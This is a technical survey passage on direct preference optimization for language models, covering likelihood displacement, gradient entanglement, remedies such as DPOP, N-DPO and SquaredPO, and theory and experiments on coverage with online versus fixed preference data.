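Suppose token vectors have two coordinates and the first runs from denial to agreement. Let "Never" be (−2, 1), "No" be (−1, 1) and "Yes" be (1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction (1, 0), because "No" is the milder denial. A step of size 1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the three tokens started with probabilities 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, they end at 0.01, 0.53 and 0.46. The loss has fallen, because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But "No" has also become less likely, and the probability it lost has gone to "Yes".

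Training also changes the token vectors, which raises the chosen token's logit, so displacement occurs only when the change in $h$ has the larger effect. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token gains less probability, or loses more, when its vector has a larger dot product with the rejected token's vector. The same happens when the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$.

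### Gradient entanglement

Longer responses raise the same problem, since both responses share the model's parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyze a single DPO step. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The step moves the parameters by $C(g^+ - g^-)$, where $C$ combines the step size, $\beta$ and the pair's weight. For a small step, the log-probabilities then change by

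$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx C\,\big(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \lVert g^-\rVert^2\big).$$

Each change depends on the other response's gradient through the dot product $g^+\!\cdot g^-$. Yuan and colleagues call this *gradient entanglement*. The difference between the two log-probabilities always grows, by $C\lVert g^+ - g^-\rVert^2$, but there are three ways for it to do so:

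- If the dot product is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls.
- If it lies between them and the rejected gradient is the longer one, both fall.
- If it lies between them and the chosen gradient is the longer one, both rise.

For example, if the squared gradient lengths are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the dot product is 5, the chosen log-probability changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. With the lengths swapped, they change by $+4C$ and $+C$. Yuan and colleagues saw both joint falls and joint rises when they trained on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The rejected gradient was often longer, which makes a joint fall more likely. They also prove, in simplified settings, that the dot product grows as the two responses share more tokens.

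The source of each response can affect both quantities. Unlikely tokens produce larger gradients on their logits, so an outside response will often have a larger gradient norm than a self-sampled one of the same length. A joint fall should therefore be more likely when the rejected response comes from outside the model, and less likely when the chosen response does. However, two samples from the same model tend to resemble each other, which raises the dot product when both responses are self-sampled. These expectations come from the formula, and differences in length or topic could easily outweigh them.

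Computing full gradients for every pair is expensive, so Razin and colleagues use a cheaper measure, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions in the chosen response and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \!\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen response to become less likely, $g^+\!\cdot g^- - \lVert g^+\rVert^2 > 0$, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. In the exact theorem, each product of two hidden vectors has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to 1.

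To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model, the higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell. In the lowest group, the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. However, CHES partly reflects length. Nearly all the dot products between hidden vectors are positive, so a longer rejected response raises the score, and high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses.

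A chosen response can also lose probability because of other pairs in the dataset. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons than the model currently predicts. At the start, the model predicts even odds, so a response that always wins should rise. The chosen response did rise when they took one step on a single pair, but many chosen responses fell when the step used a whole batch.

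They attribute the difference to similarities in meaning between responses to different prompts. The formula behind their theorem contains only the response's own squared gradient and no dot products with the gradients of other responses, so it leaves out the interactions that cause displacement, both within a pair and between pairs. Razin and colleagues' single-token results show that interactions within a pair can be enough to cause displacement.

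### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also found catastrophic displacement in a realistic task with self–self pairs. They wanted to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and used a judge model to label whether each was a refusal. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

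After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. In those pairs, DPO pushed up the probability of one refusal and pushed down that of a similar one, much like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Training on these pairs alone also lowered the refusal rate.

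Two comparisons help identify the cause. In one, the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. These were still self–self pairs, so self-sampling alone doesn't explain the failure. Low-scoring pairs more often matched a refusal with a non-refusal. In the other, the researchers used "gold" responses from a range of other models. With these outside–outside pairs, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate didn't drop. But the gold pairs differed in more than source, because human raters had labelled them and the two responses in each pair may have been less alike.

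### A limit on self-sampled pairs

There is also an exact link between source and displacement. Take a fresh sample $y$ from the reference policy, for one prompt. Its average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

Any change away from the reference policy lowers the average log-probability of the reference policy's samples, because no other distribution fits those samples as well on average as the one that produced them. This follows from the definition of the KL divergence, taken here with the reference policy first, which reverses the order in the reinforcement learning objective.

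Now suppose that both members of every pair are such samples and that nobody drops any pairs. The label decides which sample counts as chosen, but it doesn't change the two samples. If $A$ is the average chosen log-ratio, $R$ the average rejected one and $K$ the KL divergence above, averaged over prompts, then

$$A + R = -2K.$$

The average gain of the chosen responses therefore cannot exceed the average loss of the rejected ones. This holds however the labels came about and whatever loss trained the policy. Writing $M = A - R$ for the average difference that DPO tries to increase, we get

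$$A = \tfrac{M}{2} - K, \qquad R = -\tfrac{M}{2} - K.$$

Likelihood displacement occurs on average exactly when $K$ is larger than $M/2$. If $M = 20$ and $K = 4$, the chosen responses have gained 6 and the rejected ones have lost 14. If $M = 20$ and $K = 15$, the chosen responses have lost 5 and the rejected ones have lost 25. For a small first step, $M$ grows in proportion to the step and $K$ only with its square, so the chosen responses should become more likely at first. They become less likely later if the policy drifts far from the reference without separating chosen from rejected responses enough to compensate.

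For responses from some other distribution $\mu$, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta).$$

The first term is zero when $\mu$ is the reference policy. For outside responses it is positive, and it is the most that their average log-probability can rise. This limit is high for a teacher's answers that are unlikely under the model, so the chosen responses in outside–self pairs can become much more likely. SFT on the chosen responses before DPO lowers the limit by bringing the reference policy closer to $\mu$. In self–outside pairs whose chosen responses are unselected samples from the reference policy, the limit is zero, so the average chosen log-ratio cannot be positive.

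Filtering loosens the bound for self–self pairs, since the responses that remain are no longer typical samples. Consider Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics pairs, which match a correct sample with an incorrect one. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the identity becomes

$$p\,A + (1-p)\,R = -K,$$

so the chosen responses can gain at most $(1-p)/p$ times what the rejected ones lose. On a hard problem with $p = 0.1$ that is nine times as much, and on an easy one with $p = 0.9$ it is a ninth. Choosing the best and worst of many samples has a similar effect, because the bound then applies to all the samples together, including the ones that nobody trained on.

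A finite training set also loosens the bound. The identity is an average over everything the reference policy might write, while DPO trains on perhaps one pair per prompt. The model can memorize those chosen responses and raise their probability without raising the probability of new samples. Checking the bound therefore requires new pairs, sampled from the reference policy at temperature 1. If the samples come from the trained policy instead, the average log-ratio is $+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is never negative.

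Razin and colleagues broke ties instead of discarding them, so their refusal data had a pair for every prompt, which is close to the case the bound describes. The displacement they saw is consistent with the bound but doesn't follow from it, because the chosen responses could have become more likely if the policy had drifted less.

### How common displacement is and which tokens cause it

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked all 92,900 chosen responses in TL;DR while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs. The median chosen log-ratio became negative, which means that at least half of the chosen responses had lost probability. Of the responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. This percentage measures how persistent displacement was, not how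 many responses it affected. It was only 35.57% with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and UltraFeedback.

Longer training also made the Llama model worse. Its summaries beat the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Displacement grew over the same period, but so did overfitting in general, so the timing alone doesn't show that displacement caused the decline.

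Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO on UltraFeedback changed the log-probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigns to individual tokens. Most changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest drop in each response was typically about 10, which makes that token around 22,000 times less likely. The largest drop among several hundred tokens will always look extreme next to the rest, but this gap is large, and Im and colleagues conclude that a few outlier tokens cause much of the displacement.

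This could explain why DPO often improves a model's answers while making the chosen responses much less likely. In a 200-token response, a drop of 10 in log-probability at one position lowers the average per token by only 0.05, and the model can usually choose a different word there. Concentrated displacement can still be harmful, because a single token, such as "Yes" or "No", can determine the content of a response.

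### Raising the chosen response directly

One remedy is to add an SFT term for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering by CHES score raised the refusal rate more. But the SFT term easily outweighs the DPO term. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the push on the chosen response has the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(\cdot) + \alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT part is 20 times as large as the DPO part at the start. The DPO part then shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair, while $\alpha$ stays the same. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, the SFT term drove the probability of the chosen responses towards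 1 and took the model far from the reference policy.

DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty only when the chosen response has fallen below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\hat r(y^+)\big)\Big).$$

DPOP adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its starting value. Above that value, the loss is identical to DPO's, so the model can still reduce the loss just by making the rejected response less likely. In a toy task, Cho and colleagues found that DPOP kept the chosen response from becoming less likely but barely raised its probability on some prompts, while responses outside the training pairs became more likely.

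Im and colleagues compared both methods with their own, N-DPO, after training three models on UltraFeedback. N-DPO penalizes changes in the combined probability of the two responses. Writing $\bar\pi$ for a response's probability per token (the geometric mean over its tokens), the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)^2.$$

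If the rejected response becomes less likely, the chosen one has to become more likely to keep the total probability constant. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
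| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

The SFT term made two of the three models worse than they had been before any preference training, and DPOP lost all of DPO's gains. A likely reason is that UltraFeedback's chosen responses come from other models, some probably weaker than Llama-3.1, and an SFT term trains the model to imitate them whether or not they are better than its own answers. If the chosen responses were unselected samples from the model itself, the SFT term's gradient would average zero at the first step.

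Average scores on seven general tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points with DPOP and fell by 1.6 to 3.3 with DPO. The changes with N-DPO ranged from −1.0 to +3.0. N-DPO has an extra setting to tune, and its penalty makes less sense when both responses are bad, because it keeps probability on two responses the model should avoid.

### Limiting the push on the rejected response

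The other family of remedies leaves the chosen side alone and weakens the downward push. The simplest version, which Yan and colleagues used, gives each side its own $\beta$. With $u^+$ and $u^-$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta^+ u^+ - \beta^- u^-\big).$$

In the gradient-entanglement formula, the change in the chosen log-probability is now proportional to $\beta^+\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \beta^-\,g^+\!\cdot g^-$. In the earlier example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and a dot product of 5, the chosen response rises once $\beta^-$ is below 0.8 times $\beta^+$. But if $\beta^-$ is below about 0.56 times $\beta^+$, the rejected response rises too. The right ratio depends on the pair, so a single setting for the whole dataset will be too strong for some pairs and too weak for others.

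Lan and colleagues' method, MaPPO, sets the ratio separately for each pair by multiplying the rejected log-ratio by the difference between the two responses' reward scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the printer example, MaPPO raised the chosen response's log-probability from −14.3 to −10.4, whereas DPO had lowered it to −121.5. The rejected response's log-probability still fell to −321.1. The score difference of 0.04 leaves only 4% of the usual downward push on that response, so training on other pairs probably caused most of that drop. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate was 30.6% with MaPPO and 18.2% with DPO. MaPPO depends on a reward model with meaningful absolute scores, and when the two scores are nearly equal, it does little more than push up the chosen response's probability.

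Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, change the ratio during training instead. Their multiplier on the rejected side is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\hat r(y^+) - \tau}{\hat r(y^-)},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where the target margin $\tau$ grows with the combined length of the two responses. The rejected response gets the full push until the pair reaches the target and a weaker one afterwards. In models that answer questions about images, this stopped the fall in the chosen responses' implicit reward. Once a pair is well past its target, though, the model learns little more from the rejected response.

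A more selective approach weakens the push more on some rejected tokens than on others. A wrong solution often contains correct steps, and pushing those down can make the chosen response less likely too. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) measure how closely each rejected token's gradient aligns with the gradients of chosen responses. The closer the alignment, the less they push the token down. Their weights range from 0.27 to 0.73, whereas DPO would use 1.

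A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model averaged 41.99 on 11 benchmarks when trained with GAW-PO and 41.02 with DPO. Most of that gain came from two benchmarks, and the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 3.5 points. The difference was much larger at low $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.002$, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, which suggests that the choice of which tokens get the weaker push matters. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

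Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, limits how much the model can gain by lowering the rejected response. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference policy's. In terms of the log-ratios, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,u^+ - \beta \log\big(\lambda\,e^{u^-} + 1 - \lambda\big)\Big).$$

The logarithm inside the brackets can't go below $\log(1-\lambda)$, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. At the recommended $\lambda = 0.5$, that limit is −0.69. If there is only one pair and the loss never rises, the same limit applies to the change in the chosen response's log-probability, so its probability can't drop below $1-\lambda$ times its starting value. With many pairs this guarantee no longer holds, because the total loss can fall even when the probability of one chosen response drops further than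 that.

Bounded-DPO had the best scores in Cho and colleagues' comparison. On IFEval, a test of 541 instructions, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 with Bounded-DPO and 25.3 with DPO, and a 7-billion-parameter one scored 74.3 and 72.7. The smaller model solved 30.0% of grade-school mathematics problems with Bounded-DPO and 27.5% with DPO. Cho and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence.

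Bounded-DPO gives up most of the downward push on the rejected response. Once that response has lost 5 units of log-probability, which is a small change for a long text, the push is below 1% of what DPO would apply with the same weight. From then on, the method is close to SFT on the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as that response becomes more likely.

SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, changes the measure of distance from the reference policy. The same DPO loss results if the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, the best policy gives each of those responses at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its starting probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Pipano and colleagues chose a different penalty that avoids this. The loss becomes

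$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,u^+ e^{-u^+} - \beta\,u^- e^{-u^-}\big).$$

The exponential factor grows very quickly as the log-ratio becomes more negative. A fall in the chosen response therefore raises the loss sharply, while a small fall in the rejected one is enough to bring it close to zero. At $\beta = 0.01$, if the rejected response's log-ratio has fallen by 6 and the chosen one's hasn't changed, the pair's weight is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, compared with 0.49 under DPO.

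In the TL;DR experiment, 4.21% of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch kept becoming less likely under SquaredPO, compared with 99.63% under DPO. SquaredPO's win rate over the starting model stayed at about 51% for all four epochs, so it barely improved on that model. DPO's win rate was slightly higher than SquaredPO's after one epoch but lower after long training.

SquaredPO also limits how much more likely the chosen response can become. The function $u e^{-u}$ peaks at $u = 1$, so once the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start, making it more likely increases the loss. This limit matters little when the model already writes the chosen response often, but it is a serious restriction when the chosen response is a teacher's answer that the model would almost never produce, because learning that answer could require raising its log-probability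 by many units.

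## What goes wrong when neither response comes from the model?

With outside–outside pairs from a fixed dataset, annotators never see the policy's own responses, even after training has changed the policy. The mismatch between the responses in the data and those the policy produces is called *distribution shift*.

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, but the dataset only compares A with B. Annotators prefer A in 80% of the comparisons, and β is 1. Since the reference policy gives A and B the same probability and σ(log 4) = 0.8, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained policy makes A four times as likely as B. Many policies meet that condition, including the last two in this table.

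| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| First solution | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Second solution | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.78 |

The second solution gives C, the worst response, nine times out of ten, yet it fits every pair as well as the first. The KL penalty in the reinforcement learning objective would distinguish the two because it includes C, which the DPO loss leaves out. Self-sampled pairs would also reveal the problem quickly, because 18% of pairs drawn from the second solution would compare C with A or B, and annotators would usually reject C.

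The solution that training reaches depends on the starting point and on how the network generalizes. If each response had its own independent logit, C's logit would never change, and training would end with probabilities of about 0.73 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.08 for C, which is harmless. If the logits were still independent but A, B and C had started at 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, C would rise to 0.14, because B would lose more probability than A gained. In a real network the responses share parameters, so C's probability can change much more, as that of "Yes" did when the model learned to prefer "No" to "Never".

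### When unseen responses should gain

Moving probability to unseen responses can also be useful. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give an example in which each response has two features and its logit is a weighted sum of them. Let B be (1, 0), A be (½, ½) and C be (0, 1). Preferring A to B shifts weight from the first feature to the second, which lowers B's logit, raises C's and leaves A's unchanged. If all three start equally likely and the two logits move by 1, the probabilities become 0.24 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.67 for C. Both responses in the dataset have become less likely, but if C really is the best response, DPO has found something better than anything in its data. (The rewards printed in the paper make C the worst response, so this version reverses them.)

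They also tested this in simulation, using 100 responses with 16 features and 10,000 preference pairs drawn from only 50 of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. In a second simulation, 500 responses shared no features, so comparisons between some of them gave no information about the others, but the average probability of the unseen responses still rose. This result must depend on details of the set-up, because plain gradient descent on independent logits, starting from a uniform policy, would slightly lower that average.

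### Global and partial coverage

*Coverage* measures how far the data include the responses that the trained policy, or a better one, would produce. If the data come from a distribution $\mu$, the coverage of a policy $\pi$ depends on the largest value of

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

If the policy produces a response half the time and the data contain it once in a thousand, the ratio of the two frequencies is 500. An error in the implicit reward of that response barely changes the average error on the data, but it counts 500 times as much in the average over the policy's own output.

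Song and colleagues distinguish two coverage conditions. *Global coverage* requires the ratio to stay below some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy, including one that always writes the rarest response in the data. *Partial coverage* requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Their theorems assume that the data come from the reference policy, so strictly speaking they compare a fixed dataset with fresh sampling. Data from another source could have better or worse coverage than data from the reference policy.

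If DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's samples, then the policy DPO produces falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, measured in reward minus the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning with an equally accurate reward model has the same bound, but with the smaller, partial constant in place of $C_{\text{glo}}$, if the reward model's outputs stay between $-R'$ and $R'$.

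The difference comes from the limit on the rewards, which DPO's implicit reward doesn't have. When the rewards are bounded, neither the KL divergence nor any response's log-ratio under the best policy can exceed $2R'/\beta$, and only policies within that KL divergence need coverage.

Both constants can be enormous in practice. A 200-token response with a probability of $6 \times 10^{-61}$ makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ larger than $10^{60}$. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence stays below 20, but a single response could become $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times as likely. The theorems show that the methods differ, but we can't use them to predict how large the difference will be for a particular language model.

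Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the stronger condition by constructing a case with three responses, one of which has zero probability under the reference policy. The learned policy slightly underestimates the rewards of the other two. If each implicit reward is 0.01 too low and $\beta = 0.1$, both probabilities are $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of their ideal values. The missing 9.5% goes to the third response, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. A language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence would be finite. If the third response had a probability of $10^{-60}$ under the reference policy, it would add about 13 to the divergence.

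Another construction works without zero probabilities. One response has probability $1/n^4$ under the reference policy, and its implicit reward is too high by $n$, while the implicit rewards of all other responses are correct. As $n$ grows, the mean squared error, $n^2/n^4 = 1/n^2$, shrinks, but the KL divergence with the reference policy as its first argument grows without limit. With $n = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$ and true rewards of zero, the error is 0.01 and the divergence is about 91. The policy now generates this response almost every time, though 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy would probably not include it.

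These are worst cases, and DPO won't necessarily reach them. Song and colleagues test the theory more directly by adding the missing KL penalty. Their method, HyPO, trains on the same fixed pairs as DPO but also uses unlabeled samples from the current policy to estimate its KL divergence from the reference. On TL;DR summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO's divergence was lower than DPO's (49 versus 69) and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was higher (50.5% versus 44.4%). With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 45 to 27 and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. This supports the theory's account of what fixed data lack, although HyPO still won less often than PPO did in earlier work.

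### How coverage improves over rounds

The theory above treats coverage as fixed, but coverage changes when a model samples new pairs after each round of training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze this process in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs, an annotator labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone, using the same original reference policy every time.

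Their main result rests on several assumptions:

- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards.
- The target policy, the best solution of the KL-penalized objective, is the reference policy reweighted by a weighted sum of fixed features.
- The target policy's responses vary in every feature direction.
- Coverage worsens with distance from the target in a sufficiently regular way.

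Each round must also find the exact minimum of the DPO loss within the allowed range of weights. Real language models change their features during training and rarely reach an exact minimum, so the result describes a simplified version of DPO.

Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's weights and the target's after $k$ rounds. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage at distance $r$, now defined by comparing how much the features vary under the two policies. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the guarantee for one round has the form

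$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $a$ collects the constants. A policy closer to the target has better coverage, so its next batch is more informative and brings it closer still.

For example, if $C(r) = e^{2r}$ (the general upper bound), $a/n = 0.01$ and the starting distance is 3, the guaranteed distance falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. If all five batches came from the starting policy, it would fall only to 0.90. Batches must also be large enough for the guarantee to improve on the starting distance. With batches a quarter as large, the first round guarantees only a distance of 4.0.

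Kim and colleagues prove that, above a threshold batch size, the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. They also compare the total number of samples needed to get within distance $\varepsilon$ of a target at distance up to $R$, with $\beta$ of about $1/R$. In the worst case, any method that samples only from the starting policy needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ samples. On-policy DPO needs on the order of the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$, up to further logarithmic factors. With $R = 3$, $C(R) = 400$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 4 million samples for such a method and 90,000 for on-policy DPO, ignoring constants. Both need at least about $C(R)$ samples to get started, so on-policy training does not help a model that almost never writes an informative response.

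### What the 2024 experiments ruled out

Before this theory existed, a Google DeepMind team ran experiments to find the cause in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the ground truth and relabelled four datasets: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs and used it to label fresh samples from the policy. Both methods therefore learned from the same original labels, and both used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target.

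The researchers compared policies' win rates on 2,048 prompts at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers tuned only the offline method extensively. The gap was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two datasets. The researchers then tested five possible explanations.

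| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of responses | Save all pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Sample both responses from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies rank responses less accurately | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little correlation among offline policies |
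| The loss compares two responses | Run SFT on the better response only | Gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrows slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Offline training on the saved pairs in their original order repeats the online run update for update. A little shuffling did no harm, but complete shuffling removed most of the advantage, even though the responses and labels were the same. Kim and colleagues' theory can't explain this, because the exact minimum of a loss doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. The softmax calculation may explain it: shuffling trains the early policy on responses that only a later policy would be likely to write, and trains the later policy on early responses it is no longer likely to write.

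Static coverage did explain more in some cases. With SFT on the better response, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Keeping the data in its original order also helped less in larger models on two of the three datasets tested. So the order of the data seems to matter most for small models and for losses that lower a response's probability.

The quality test shows that good outside responses are not enough. The finished online policy had a high win rate, but a new policy trained on pairs of its responses barely improved. A loss that depends only on the difference between two responses does little to teach the model what they have in common, which may include most of what makes them good. Pairing responses from early and late in the online run increased the contrast, but training on these pairs didn't beat training on the original dataset either.

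The researchers had first run SFT on both responses in every pair, so the original dataset was fairly close to the starting policy. The main comparison, between fresh samples and this dataset, therefore doesn't measure the effect of using responses from a very different model.

### When fresh samples matter

To test when on-policy sampling helps, Tajwar and colleagues built tasks in which they controlled which responses were best. In their Min Length task, shorter responses were better, so the best ones were unlikely under the reference policy. In Mode Length, the best responses were close to the average length of 203 tokens, which the model already produced often. In Skew Length, shorter responses were also better, but 95% of the preference data came from artificially shortened texts.

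They varied how old the samples were by drawing 64 to 256 at a time and training on them in batches of 64. Fresher samples improved results in Min Length and even more so in Skew Length, but made almost no difference in Mode Length. On-policy DPO likewise beat offline DPO in Min Length and Skew Length, while all methods performed similarly in Mode Length. The Mode Length result fits the coverage theory, since a policy that barely has to change needs little coverage beyond its starting point.

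Tajwar and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT on the chosen responses, using fixed data for both, to see whether pushing down the rejected responses helped. DPO did much better than SFT when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy, and about as well when they were already likely. Fixed pairs can therefore move a policy a long way. On-policy sampling and the downward push each improved results on their own, and combining them worked best.

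In 2026, Kim and colleagues compared five rounds of on-policy DPO on TL;DR with five passes over the pairs from the first round, averaging over five runs. The on-policy model kept improving, while the other model levelled off and then got worse after the first pass. Both models began with the same self-sampled data, so the result supports refreshing the samples but doesn't show what happens when responses come from other models.

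They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0% before training and 41.3% after three passes of off-policy DPO. With on-policy DPO, it reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after the first, second and third rounds. Off-policy DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 57.2 to 55.5. These results extend the advantage of fresh samples seen in the 2024 experiments to a stronger model, but also show that a fixed dataset can provide most of the gain in win rate.

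### The case for fixed outside data

Training on fixed data takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate responses during training. In the chat experiments of Song and colleagues, one pass of DPO took 3 hours on eight A100 processors, while HyPO took 18. HyPO needs no labels for its new samples, so a method that also has to score them would need more compute. A fixed dataset can also include careful human judgments, and many models can train on it.

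Training on fixed pairs also avoids some kinds of instability. Tajwar and colleagues found that their most on-policy runs were sometimes unstable. In the DeepMind experiments, the learned preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the preference model's training data. Online training eventually overfitted to the preference model's errors, and the win rate fell. Offline training had the same problem at high KL divergence. Fixed data therefore don't prevent overfitting, but they avoid repeatedly using a preference model to judge responses unlike those it learned from.

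The strongest reason to use outside data is that it can contain good responses the model would not find. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, the model will need about a million attempts to produce it once, while another model or a person may write it on the first try. When responses come from another source, the coverage term in Kim and colleagues' lower bound depends on that source instead of the starting policy. Kim and colleagues also design a fixed sampling distribution that, when mixed equally with the model's own samples, reaches the target in two rounds, however poor the starting coverage is.

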